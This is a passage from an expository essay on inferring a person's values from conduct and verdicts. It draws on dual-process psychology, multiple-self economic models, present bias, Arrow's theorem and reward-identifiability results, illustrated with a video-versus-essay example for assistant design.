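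De Neys was one of the five who had defended the theory, but in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2022) he criticizes two other assumptions. One is exclusivity, the idea that some responses can come only from intuition and others only from deliberation. The other is that the mind has a switch that turns deliberation on when it is needed. According to *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* (2023), when people give a quick answer and then have time to rethink, the great majority of those who end with the analytical answer had already given it the first time. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* (2025) likewise suggests that fast processing can pick up logical structure. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) describes a further challenge, that the supposed systems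 differ only in degree, for example in how much they use working memory.

The donut model survives most of this criticism, because it requires two rewards and two discount rates rather than two kinds of thinking. The switch is harder to defend, because the model has system 2 weigh the control cost before every choice, and people often eat a donut without weighing anything. Their conduct is then weak evidence of how high the control cost would have been. The criticism also removes a reason for trusting $r_2$. If good answers can arrive quickly and slow thinking often just repeats them, an objective is no more trustworthy because a person pursued it through slow thinking.

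Deliberation can also follow conduct instead of guiding it. *The Dual Process model* (2025) summarizes a revised theory in which several intuitions compete. If deliberation fails to override the strongest intuition, people may use deliberation to justify it. The video user might tell herself at eleven at night that she needed to unwind, and report the next morning that videos were the better choice. Her verdict would then agree with her conduct because the conduct produced it, and a designer who treated the two as independent signals would be double-counting. Asking her before the evening as well as after it would help to detect this. Asking again a month later would also help, although she may well believe the excuse by then if she has kept repeating it.

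Endorsed habits create the opposite difficulty. A driver who fastens her seat belt without thinking, or a father who picks up his crying child before he has considered it, acts automatically and would still endorse the action after any amount of reflection. Masatlioglu and Vu treat agreement between the systems as an important special case of their model. People can also deliberate about how to satisfy a desire they reject. Robinson and Berridge note that addicted people often show great ingenuity in finding money, locating a supplier and negotiating a purchase, which all take planning. They call the division between goal-directed plans and habits artificial and too simple. Frankfurt's unwilling addict could plan very well how to satisfy a craving he wishes he didn't have.

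It is more promising to distinguish the systems by how they learn, which also explains why each might have information the other lacks. Peysakhovich cites work by Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman that models system 1 as a learner that repeats what has been rewarding and system 2 as a planner that predicts consequences. After a few donuts, system 1 has learned that donuts are delicious, but it has no good way to learn about harm that comes years later. System 2 can take that harm into account because it can use information the dieter has only read. But experience can teach people things that reading doesn't. People whose own investments have collapsed in value choose differently from people who only know that such collapses happen.

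On this view, a person who reflects well treats her urges as evidence. If the video user has started forty acclaimed novels and lost interest in most of them, her reluctance to start another may reflect what she has learned about how much she enjoys such books. Her verdict that reading is better may come from a plan she made before she had that experience. She might conclude that she should choose different books, or that videos suit her evenings better than she had thought. Either conclusion would combine the results of both systems, and neither $r_1$ nor $r_2$ alone would describe what she endorses after reflection.

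## Several selves in one person: planners, doers and selves over time

Many economists divide a person into several selves, where psychologists speak of two systems. In some models the selves coexist, and a farsighted self tries to restrain an impulsive one. In others the selves succeed one another, so the video user who makes a plan on Monday and the one who breaks it on Tuesday count as different players in a game. Most models of both kinds need only one set of values, although they seem to give a person more than one objective.

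### Planners and doers

In his Nobel lecture, published by Chicago Booth, the economist Richard Thaler describes a dinner he gave for other economists when he was a graduate student. His guests ate half a bowl of cashews in a few minutes, so he took the rest to the pantry. They thanked him, then wondered why they were pleased. According to a basic axiom of economics, an extra option can't make people worse off, because they can always turn it down.

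*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1977) explains such cases by treating a person as an organization. The doer cares only about current pleasure. The planner tries to maximize the sum of the doer's utilities over time, and has the same trouble with the doer as a firm's owners have with its managers. She can impose a rule, such as putting the nuts in the pantry, or make the doer feel guilty. Guilt makes him stop eating sooner but reduces the pleasure of every bite. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) notes that such self-control problems can keep people from carrying out their best plans even when they can work those plans out. These problems therefore differ from the errors people make in logic puzzles.

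Shefrin (2025) calls the planner-doer model the first formal economic model of a two-system approach to individual decisions. But the planner has no tastes of her own. She wants what a lifetime of doers would want in total, so she and the doer disagree about how much the future matters, not about how enjoyable something like eating cashews is.

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, describe a game between one patient long-run self and a sequence of short-run selves, each of whom acts in a single period and cares only about that period. In every period, the long-run self first chooses how much self-control to use. Self-control changes what the short-run self wants but lowers both selves' utility. The short-run self then does what it most prefers, so the long-run self can predict and control the action. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the game's outcomes are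 the same as the solutions to an ordinary optimization problem for one person whose utility falls when they use self-control.

The two selves again agree on how good each period's outcome is and differ only in how they regard the future. Fudenberg and Levine find the language of selves suggestive, but say their model could equally describe a single self whose behavior comes from two interacting subsystems.

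Dividing the person still helps to explain behavior. Suppose someone withdraws money from the bank in the morning and spends it at night. The short-run self at the bank gains nothing from a larger withdrawal, because a different short-run self will spend the money. The long-run self can therefore limit the amount with almost no self-control. If the same person unexpectedly finds a small sum in her pocket on a night out, the model predicts she will spend all of it. Similarly, the video user might easily set a limit on her app at breakfast but find it hard to close the app at eleven at night.

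These predictions depend on what counts as one period. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self‐Control*, found that a model whose short-run self cares only about the current period is too sensitive to the timing of decisions, and even to added periods in which no one acts. They solve this by giving the short-run self some concern for the future, which also makes the two selves more alike.

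### The same evening, a day earlier

David Laibson, another economist, models a person as a series of selves, one for each period. Here a self is simply the person at a particular moment, with the power to make that moment's choice and no direct control over later ones. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, write the value that a self at time 0 puts on a stream of utilities $u_0, u_1, \dots, u_T$ as

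$$U_0 = u_0 + \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta^t u_t$$

The factor $\delta$ is an ordinary discount for each period of delay. The factor $\beta$, a number of at most 1, reduces the value of everything that is not immediate and so measures present bias. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ of the Boltzmann model.)

Suppose the user has an essay to write. Watching a video is worth 6 to her that evening, and an evening of work on the essay is worth 10 to her the next day. She halves the value of anything delayed, however long the delay, so $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$.

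| When she compares them | Video | Essay | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | $0.5 \times 6 = 3$ | $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ | Essay |
| That evening | 6 | $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ | Video |

On Monday she plans to work on her essay on Tuesday evening, but when the time comes she watches a video instead. The essay is worth 10 to her and the video 6 on both days. Her preference changes only because the video is immediate by Tuesday evening, while the essay's benefit is still delayed. The same values therefore lead her both to make the plan and to abandon it.

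If that were all, the user would never work on her essay unless she found a way to restrict her later choices. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who has studied impulsiveness since the 1970s, thinks people can also bargain with their future selves, by which he means the states of motivation they expect to be in later. A person who sees today's choice as a test case for similar choices in the future has more reason to make the patient choice. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but all do worse if everyone cheats. The lines people draw between cooperating and cheating become their personal rules, such as "no videos on a weeknight".

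The essay example has this structure if she faces the same choice again tomorrow. The table gives the total value of both evenings as she sees it tonight.

| | Essay tomorrow | Video tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Video tonight | $6 + 5 = 11$ | $6 + 3 = 9$ |
| Essay tonight | $5 + 5 = 10$ | $5 + 3 = 8$ |

If tonight's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's, she gains 1 unit by watching the video, whatever she does tomorrow. But if she expects to do the same tomorrow as tonight, she is choosing between 10 units for working and 9 for watching, so she works. Her resolve depends on that expectation, so a single lapse could lead her to lose more than one evening of work.

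Personal rules make conduct harder to interpret. An algorithm that knew about the halving but not the rule would see her working when a video was worth 6 and infer that the essay was worth more than 12, although its true value is 10. The usual formula for combining signals would make the mistake worse, because it treats her evenings as independent given the reward, whereas she works each evening partly for the sake of the other evenings.

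### Fruit next week, chocolate today

Read and van Leeuwen tested for reversals with 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They asked each person to choose a free snack to receive in a week's time, from apples, bananas, two kinds of chocolate bar, crisps and coated nuts. A week later they came back, pretended not to know what each person had chosen, and told people they could have any snack they wanted. To vary hunger, they made each offer either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, which gave four groups of 50. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures for how many people switched.

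| Hunger at the advance choice | Hunger on the day | Chose fruit in advance | Of these, switched to an unhealthy snack | Took fruit on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Satisfied | 74% | 62% | about 30% |
| Hungry | Satisfied | 56% | 69% | about 18% |
| Satisfied | Hungry | 44% | 82% | about 12% |
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% | about 8% |

About 70 of the 99 people who had asked for fruit switched to something unhealthy, but only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. If a single reward and random noise had produced both choices, roughly equal numbers should have switched in each direction.

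Present bias can explain the difference between advance and immediate choices, even though both snacks arrive at the same moment, if more of the benefit of fruit comes later. In Read and van Leeuwen's illustration, a healthy snack is worth 25 when eaten and 200 afterwards, while an unhealthy one is worth 100 at both times. If people value later benefits at half, the unhealthy snack is worth more when they choose what to eat immediately, by 150 to 125. When they choose in advance, all the benefits are in the future and are halved, so the healthy snack is worth more, by 112.5 to 100.

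People's failure to predict how hungry they would be doesn't fully explain why they switched. Some chose after lunch what they would eat after lunch on another day, so they could judge their future hunger by how hungry they were then. Most of those who asked for fruit still switched. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Both want their future selves to show self-control that they don't want to exercise now.

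The advance choices were less cool-headed than this suggests, because people's hunger when choosing influenced what they asked for a week ahead. Among people due to get their snack after lunch, 74 percent of those who chose after lunch asked for fruit, compared with 56 percent of those who chose while hungry. On the day, when both groups had just had lunch, about 30 percent of the first group took fruit, compared with about 18 percent of the second. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that having planned to eat fruit gave people some reason to stick to it, much as a personal rule would, but they proposed this after seeing the data. Their experiment compares advance choices with immediate ones, but they never asked participants which snack was better.

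### Learning from a broken plan

The reward-learning algorithm in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* models present bias by assuming that an agent has a single utility function and multiplies the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ sets how steeply the agent discounts. The agent may be naive, expecting its future self to weigh the options as it does now, or sophisticated, correctly predicting that it will weigh them differently.

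In one simulated neighborhood, the shortest way to a vegetarian cafe goes past a donut store. A naive agent takes that route to the cafe but goes into the donut store when it gets close. A sophisticated agent with similar tastes foresees this and takes a longer way round. The naive agent's walk is hard to explain as a direct trip to either place, because it ended at the donut store and another donut store was closer to its starting point. The algorithm infers that either the agent's choices are very noisy or the agent is naive. If it is naive, it must value the cafe more than the donuts, or it would not have set out for the cafe, but not by enough to walk past the donuts once it was close.

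The same reasoning applies to the essay. Suppose an algorithm knows that the user halves the value of later rewards and that a video is worth 6, but does not know the value $E$ of the essay. Her plan to work shows that $E/2$ is more than 3, and her failure to work shows that $E/2$ is less than 6, so $E$ lies between 6 and 12. If she had kept her plan without a personal rule or any other help, the algorithm would have learned only that $E$ was above 12. The algorithm can therefore learn more about her values from a broken plan than from a kept one, as long as it has the right model of how she discounts.

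Evans and colleagues showed 50 judges three trips in which an agent went to a donut store twice and a vegetarian cafe once. A model without present bias treats the cafe trip as noise and infers that the agent prefers donuts. But the agent had taken the long way round to the cafe, as a sophisticated agent would to avoid temptation. Their algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and 27 of the 50 judges (54 percent) reached the same conclusion. A split like that could easily happen by chance if the judges were guessing. The result shows that many people don't equate what someone chooses most often with what he values most, but it is weak evidence that a majority don't.

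The judges also relied on background information. In another experiment, 120 people who had seen the agent go to the cafe on two earlier trips rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of its later routes. People without this background more often supposed that the agent preferred the farther donut store or didn't know that a nearer one was open.

This method keeps a single reward and attributes the conflict to the agent's planning. Naive and sophisticated agents with exactly the same values can make different choices because, although both discount the future, they predict their own behavior differently. The algorithm then recommends the option with the higher value before discounting, which favors the plans the agent makes well in advance. The method does not establish whether this long-run self should take priority.

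Present bias can explain why people break their plans, but not why they would plan to do what they think they shouldn't. Max, the ethics professor, could probably order next month's cheeseburger today while believing that he ought not to eat it. Present bias wouldn't explain that order, because the whole meal is in the future and the bias reduces the value of every part of it equally.

### One preference over menus

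Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain the desire to limit one's own options without any change of preference over time. A person in their model chooses a menu in the morning and an item from it later, and has a single, consistent ranking of menus. If $x$ is a vegetarian lunch and $y$ a hamburger, someone who expects to resist a tempting hamburger ranks the menus

$$\{x\} \succ \{x,y\} \succ \{y\}$$

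She would rather have the hamburger on the menu than be stuck with it, but she would be happiest if it weren't there. Gul and Pesendorfer write the value of a menu $A$ as

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

The function $u$ ranks items as she would if she could commit to one in advance, and $v$ measures how tempting each is. She picks the item with the highest $u + v$. Self-control lowers her utility by the temptation value of the most tempting item minus that of the one she picks.

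In the essay example, let $u$, each option's value the day before, be 5 for the essay and 3 for the video. The essay isn't tempting, so its $v$ is 0. The video's $v$ is 1 if it tempts her mildly and 3 if strongly.

| Menu | Mild temptation | Strong temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Essay only | 5 | 5 |
| Essay and video | $5 - 1 = 4$ (she works) | $6 - 3 = 3$ (she watches) |
| Video only | 3 | 3 |

When temptation is strong, she compares 6 with 5 in the evening, as she did under present bias. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) argue that in finite settings their approach covers all the behavior that time-inconsistent models generate and also allows for self-control. The formula has the same form as the one in the donut and kale model, with $u$ in place of system 2's reward and $v$ in place of system 1's reward multiplied by its control cost,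 so economists who believe in one preference and researchers who believe in two systems can write down the same equation.

Gul and Pesendorfer have better reason to speak of one preference than the shared equation suggests. They prove that the formula holds if and only if the ranking of menus satisfies four conditions. Three extend standard decision theory to menus: the ranking is complete and transitive, it is continuous, and mixing two menus with the same third menu never reverses their order. The fourth, which they call set betweenness, is that if a person likes menu $A$ at least as much as menu $B$, then the combined menu is no better than $A$ and no worse than $B$. A person who felt no temptation would value the combined menu exactly as much as $A$, because the two menus have the same best item.

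If she gives in to temptation and watches the video, the formula adds its $v$ once and subtracts it once, so it cancels out. She gets 3, the video's value by $u$, and nothing extra for satisfying the urge. On this view, the video's pull can only make her worse off, whereas satisfying a real second objective would have value in itself.

Set betweenness is the most contestable of the four conditions. It implies that only the most tempting item on a menu matters, and *Temptation–Driven Preferences* argues that this excludes plausible kinds of temptation. The user might find it easy to ignore either a video app or a game but exhausting to ignore both. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations could add up in this way, but they exclude this possibility so that their model stays close to the standard one. Fudenberg and Levine object to the condition about mixing menus. In experiments, people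 with more on their minds found temptation harder to resist, and Fudenberg and Levine think the best explanation is that each further unit of self-control is harder to exert than the last. Their basic model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions, but a version that includes this increasing difficulty can violate them.

### Paying to remove an option

Suppose the user can pay at breakfast to lock her video app for the evening. The accounts in this section differ on when she would pay and what her payment would show.

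| Account | Pays to remove a video she would otherwise watch? | Pays to remove a video she would resist? | What paying shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward over outcomes, no temptation | No | No | She has made a mistake |
| Present bias, naive | No, because she expects to work | No | She isn't naive |
| Present bias, sophisticated | Yes, up to 2 units | No | She expects to reverse her plan |
| Long-run and short-run selves | Yes | Yes, to save the cost of control | One self is restraining another |
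| One preference over menus | Yes, up to 2 units | Yes, up to 1 unit | She prefers to avoid temptation |

The figures come from the essay example, where at breakfast she values working at 5 and watching at 3, and mild temptation subtracts 1. If she pays to remove a video she would certainly have resisted, present bias alone can't explain it, because locking the app would not change what she does. But we couldn't tell from her payment whether she has two selves or one preference that counts temptation itself as a loss. If she doesn't pay, she may be free of temptation or merely naive about it.

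The accounts also differ on whether the lock is good for her. In the tradition that the economist Robert Strotz began in the 1950s, successive selves have different preferences, and a change is a clear improvement only if it makes all of them better off. Locking the app pleases the user at breakfast but leaves her evening self with 5 instead of 6, so it can't be a clear improvement. For Gul and Pesendorfer, her preference never changes, so removing an unwanted temptation makes her "unambiguously better off". An assistant that offered the same lock to two users with identical records would be favoring one self over another on Strotz's view, but simply helping each person on Gul and Pesendorfer's.

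### Selves as voters

If a person contains several selves that rank options differently, something has to combine their rankings before she can act. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, questions the common assumption that one person's choices raise fewer difficulties than a group's. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause had already applied Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about group choice to a single decision-maker, using the example of Goethe's Faust, who complains of two souls in his breast. *Faustian Agents* (Vienneau, 2010) explains that, under this result, someone who ranks options along several dimensions with no common measure cannot in general combine those rankings into one.

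A user might be choosing between watching videos, reading a novel and working on her essay. Part of her wants rest, part wants to learn something interesting, and part wants to do well at her job. The part that cares about her job ranks videos above the novel because she stays up too late when she reads.

| Part of her | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | Videos | Novel | Essay |
| Curiosity | Novel | Essay | Videos |
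| Career | Essay | Videos | Novel |

If the parts vote on two options at a time, videos beat the novel by two votes to one, the novel beats the essay, and the essay beats videos. This is a cycle, so her choice depends on the order in which she considers the options. If she compares the novel with the essay first, and then the winner with videos, she watches videos. If she starts with videos and the novel, she ends up working on the essay. Vienneau (2015), in *Election Paradoxes And Faustian Agents*, raises the possibility that an outsider who changes a person's circumstances could also change the voting procedure, and therefore her choice. An app that decided which two options to show this user first could change her choice in this way without changing what any part of her wants.

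Arrow proved that better voting rules can't remove the problem entirely. He required a method of combining rankings to meet five conditions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). Applied to one person, the conditions are as follows.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works whatever rankings the selves have |
| Ordering | It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle |
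| Weak Pareto | If every self prefers $x$ to $y$, so does the person |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The person's ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how the selves rank those two |
| Non-dictatorship | No single self always gets its way |

With two or more selves and at least three options, no method meets all five conditions. The theorem does not apply when the only options are videos and reading, which is one reason two-option examples make combining selves look easier than it is.

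Some of these conditions matter less within a person than in a society. A dictator wrongs the people he overrules, but a woman who always follows her considered judgment is only very self-controlled. Giving up non-dictatorship would therefore be easy to defend as an ideal, but it would misdescribe most people, since neither the planner nor the doer wins every time. One could also restrict the domain, because one person's selves may never disagree in all the ways the theorem allows. Binder (2014), in *Plural identities and preference formation*, studies people whose values are hard to compare and keeps the broad domain at the outset, because the method is supposed to work for different people, whose parts may disagree in very different ways. Dropping the ordering condition would mean accepting that a person has no overall ranking. She could still have a best choice on every menu, and Krause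 calls her way of finding it her "character".

Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, describes a similar debate among philosophers of science, who replaced voters with criteria for choosing a theory, such as accuracy and simplicity. Marcel Weber gave up non-dictatorship and let one criterion decide. Michael Morreau gave up unrestricted domain. Samir Okasha instead gave up the assumption, built into Arrow's framework, that the method may use only the order of each ranking and not the strength of the preferences behind it.

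Arrow assumed that utilities can't be compared between people because he thought it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. Within one person, that assumption is the easiest to give up. It makes more sense to ask the user how many evenings of videos she would give up to finish her essay, and people often answer such questions about themselves. Every formula that gives two objectives a weight $w$ depends on those answers being meaningful. Some comparisons may still have no answer. As Binder notes, the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that many parents think ranking their children against sums of money is incompatible with being a parent.

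Measuring how strong the user's preferences are would break her cycle. Suppose each part of her gives 2 points to its favorite option, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. All three options then tie at 3 points. If she decides over breakfast that her career matters twice as much as either rest or curiosity, the essay gets 5 points, videos 4 and the novel 3. But at eleven at night she may feel equally sure that rest deserves the double weight, which gives videos 5 points, the novel 4 and the essay 3. Her selves would disagree about the weights instead of the options, and a designer who asked for her weights only at breakfast would already have favored her morning self.

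## Can data tell one objective from several?

If the video user gives rest more weight at eleven at night than at breakfast, the difference should show up in her choices and answers. Transport economists have a test for such differences, because they often have data on both the trips people took and the trips people say they would take if, for example, the trains were faster. Around 1990, Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa worked out how to estimate one model from both kinds of data.

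To use their method on conduct and verdicts, a designer first describes each option by its attributes. Suppose evening activities differ in ease (how little effort they take) and worth (how much good they do the user later). The designer fits the Boltzmann model separately to the user's conduct and to her verdicts, and each fit gives a weight for every attribute. With $K$ attributes, this takes $2K$ weights. The designer then fits a second model in which both sources share one set of weights, except that a single number $\mu$ multiplies all of them for the verdicts. This model has $K+1$ parameters, so it imposes $K-1$ restrictions. Under it, one source can be noisier than the other, but the user must trade ease against worth at the same rate in both.

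Suppose her conduct gives weights of 2 on ease and 1 on worth, while her verdicts give 1 and 2. When she acts, one unit of ease makes up for two units of worth, but when she judges, it makes up for only half a unit. Matching the weights on ease requires $\mu = 1/2$ and matching the weights on worth requires $\mu = 2$, so no single value works. The table shows how often she favors the better of two options that differ in only one attribute, and the closest match to those rates that one shared set of weights can give with equal amounts of conduct and verdict data.

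| The options differ by one unit of | Conduct | Verdicts | Shared weights, for both sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 88% | 73% | 81% |
| Worth | 73% | 88% | 81% |

To decide whether the shared model fits too badly, economists use a test that Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published in 1993. The log-likelihood $L$ of a fitted model is the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the observed data. The test statistic is

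$$\Lambda = 2\,\big[(L_{\text{conduct}} + L_{\text{verdicts}}) - L_{\text{shared}}\big]$$

Separate weights always fit at least as well as shared ones, so the test depends on how much better they fit. If the shared model is true and $K$ is 2, $\Lambda$ exceeds 3.84 in only about 5 percent of large samples. With 100 observations for each of the four percentages from conduct and verdicts, $\Lambda$ would be about 14.6, and the designer would reject the shared weights. With ten observations for each, it would be about 1.5, and the test would miss the difference.

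The options also have to differ in at least two attributes. If they differ in only one, $\mu$ can account for any mismatch, much as a negative noise coefficient did when the user could choose only between videos and reading.

### The value of an hour on the train

Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, applied the method to a route where trains took two to three hours and buses and cars took four to six. The rail operator wanted to know how many passengers it would gain by running better carriages. The trips that 255 travelers had taken implied that people on business valued an hour of travel time at about 1,500 yen, while 434 stated choices implied about 400 yen. The model with shared weights gave an estimate of about 560 yen. Its $\mu$ of 1.33 was not significantly different from 1, so neither source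 was clearly noisier.

Morikawa and colleagues report log-likelihoods of $-149.25$ for the trips, $-271.18$ for the stated choices and $-427.59$ for the shared model, so $\Lambda$ is about 14.3. Their model shares four weights and so imposes three restrictions, for which the 5 percent threshold is about 7.8. By this test, the two sources do not share their weights.

We can't safely conclude that each traveler had two objectives. The stated choices came only from bus and car passengers, while the data on trips also covered rail passengers, and people who choose a slow way to travel may value their time less. Most respondents also answered several times, so the test treats their answers as more independent than they were. A stated choice also isn't quite a judgment about which option is better, since someone can predict that she would take the car while thinking the train better.

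Morikawa and colleagues based their forecasts only on the part of the model that describes actual trips, because the operator cared about what passengers would do. Someone designing an assistant has no equally obvious reason to favor conduct over what a person endorses on reflection.

### Other causes of a mismatch

A person with a single reward can fail the test for several reasons. In the evening, the user chooses between a video already playing and a book upstairs, while in the morning she may be comparing an ideal evening of each. She may also have learned something by morning, such as that the video was dull. The word "better" in the app's question may draw her attention to worth, and she may want to look like a reader.

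Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity*, tried the test on simulated purchases and survey answers, for which they knew the true weights. They set the test to reject shared weights wrongly 10 percent of the time. When both sources had the same true weights, it wrongly rejected them 11 percent of the time if every buyer chose from a different set of products, and 81 percent of the time if all the buyers chose from the same set. The simulations included a feature that affected purchases but was missing from the data, as a car's styling often is. With only one set of products, that feature pushed every purchase in the same direction, but the test treated a thousand purchases as independent pieces of evidence. Data from an app that offers much the same videos every night, with the same unread novel as the alternative,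 would have this problem too.

Passing the test can be equally misleading. In another simulation, survey respondents gave an attribute twice its true weight, and the missing feature inflated the estimate from purchases by a similar amount. Both sources were wrong, but the test rejected shared weights only 12 percent of the time. A user who makes excuses each morning for what she did the night before would also pass, because her conduct and her judgment of it would be wrong in similar ways.

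When the test fails, economists often let the weights differ for the attributes that made it fail and share the rest. In the example, this makes it unclear again whether the user has a bias or a second objective. Halving her verdict weights gives 0.5 on ease and 1 on worth. Adding 1.5 to ease, as a constant bias would, then gives exactly the weights in her conduct, 2 on ease and 1 on worth.

### Any reward can explain any behavior

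More data of the same kind cannot remove this ambiguity, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show in a more general setting. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever turns the reward into behavior, including every bias and limitation. The person's policy $\pi$ specifies what she does in every situation. An observer can see at most the policy, and has to find a pair for which

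$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their first theorem is that for every reward and every policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Since the theorem assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, watching the person for longer doesn't help. Whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, some reward compatible with her behavior makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

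Under Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity, preferring simpler explanations does not rule out absurd ones, such as a planner that ignores its reward. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Any pair that yields the policy contains enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Three absurd pairs come close to that limit, because each consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code.

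| Planner | Reward | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does exactly what she wants |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | $-1$ for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |

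Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also leaves behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish a plausible reward from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the planner-reward pair most people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and apparently changed it more for chocolate than for wine. The proofs also depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer was very short.

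Their reasoning also applies to people with several objectives, although they don't discuss that case. Suppose the user has two rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and an arbiter that decides how much each counts when she acts. We can put $r_1$ and the arbiter inside a planner that takes only $r_2$ as its reward. This describes a user with one reward and a complicated bias, who behaves identically in every situation. We can also take the bias out of a planner and call it a second reward. Either translation takes a few lines of code, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer one description to the other.

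The theorem still applies if we add her verdicts to the data, because answering a question is also something she does. Her answers are evidence about her reward only if we assume something about how she produces them, such as that she answers without bias when she is calm. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable reward or reasonable planning and can't come from observation alone. They also point out that people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and often agree, so people must share many of these assumptions. Few people would accept any of the three absurd pairs. It is harder to decide whether the pull of the videos is a bias or an objective, because sensible people disagree about it.

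### Counting the rankings

One could instead count the rankings needed to explain a person's choices. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) requires each choice to be the best on its menu according to at least one ranking, which may differ from menu to menu. An explanation that needs fewer rankings explains more.

With three options, two rankings can fit any pattern of choices, so the fit is not evidence that a person has two objectives. Suppose the user can watch videos, read a novel or work on her essay, and picks the novel when all three are available. One ranking puts the novel first, videos second and the essay last, while the other puts the essay first, videos second and the novel last. Whatever she chooses from any pair of options, at least one of these rankings agrees with it. There are 24 possible patterns of choice from menus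 of two or three of these options. A single ranking can produce only six of them, but for each of the 24 there is a pair of rankings that can account for it.

Kalai and colleagues prove that $N-1$ rankings are always enough for $N$ options, and that as $N$ grows, almost all patterns of choice need that many. So if two rankings are claimed to govern someone's choices among twenty activities, her choices could easily refute the claim. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies selves that combine their utilities instead of taking turns, and finds that, under one further assumption, generically at most five "reasons" are needed for every "mistake".

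Even when a few rankings can explain a person's choices, the number of rankings isn't necessarily the number of objectives he has. Kalai and colleagues describe someone who takes the most moral option unless it would leave him too badly off, in which case he does what is best for himself. Explaining his choices typically requires two rankings. Suppose a second man takes the most moral option as long as it is moral enough, and otherwise does what is best for himself. One ranking can explain his choices, with every sufficiently moral option listed in order of morality, followed by all the others in order of self-interest. He uses two standards, yet his choices look like those of someone with one objective. The count can also be too high. A guest who politely takes the second-largest slice of cake from any plate follows one simple rule, but explaining his choices requires three rankings if there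 are eight slices in all.

Verdicts help here because they are labeled separately from conduct. Kalai and colleagues let the analyst assign each choice to whichever ranking fits it. If one ranking has to explain all of the user's conduct and the other all of her verdicts, data on just three options can show that the explanation is wrong. If the explanation fits the data, her conduct and verdicts are each consistent, but she may still have only one objective. As the weights on ease and worth showed, one reward and a steady bias can produce two consistent rankings.

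### When the person is still learning

Some gaps between conduct and verdicts may be temporary. The user may not yet know which novels she enjoys, so her early choices could be poor evidence of what she wants, even if she has a single reward and no lasting bias. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can learn about such a person by seeing what she does but not how rewarding it turns out to be.

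The answer depends on how the person learns. Suppose the observer knows only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average shortfall from the best available behavior shrinks toward zero. The observer can then learn to match her best action in each situation, but can't reliably learn how good the other actions are. For example, if she watches a thriller every night, she might like all genres equally or like only thrillers. Her behavior would be the same either way, so an assistant would have no evidence for choosing something else when no thriller was available.

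The observer can do better if the person's choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern, because the frequency of her second and third choices then shows how close they are to the first in reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can recover her reward just by recording how often she takes each action. The total error grows more slowly than time, so the average error approaches zero. The observer has to know the person's noise coefficient and fix a zero point for the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann assumption is demanding, because the person must eventually estimate every reward perfectly.

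Both results assume one true reward. If the user has a lasting bias or a second objective, the same procedure will converge just as smoothly, but its estimate will describe only what drives her behavior in the evenings.

If inexperience causes the gap between her conduct and her verdicts, the gap should close as she tries more books and videos. A lasting bias or a second objective gives no reason to expect the gap to close. If it remains after several years, inexperience becomes a poor explanation, but the other two are still possible.

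### What happens when nobody records the source

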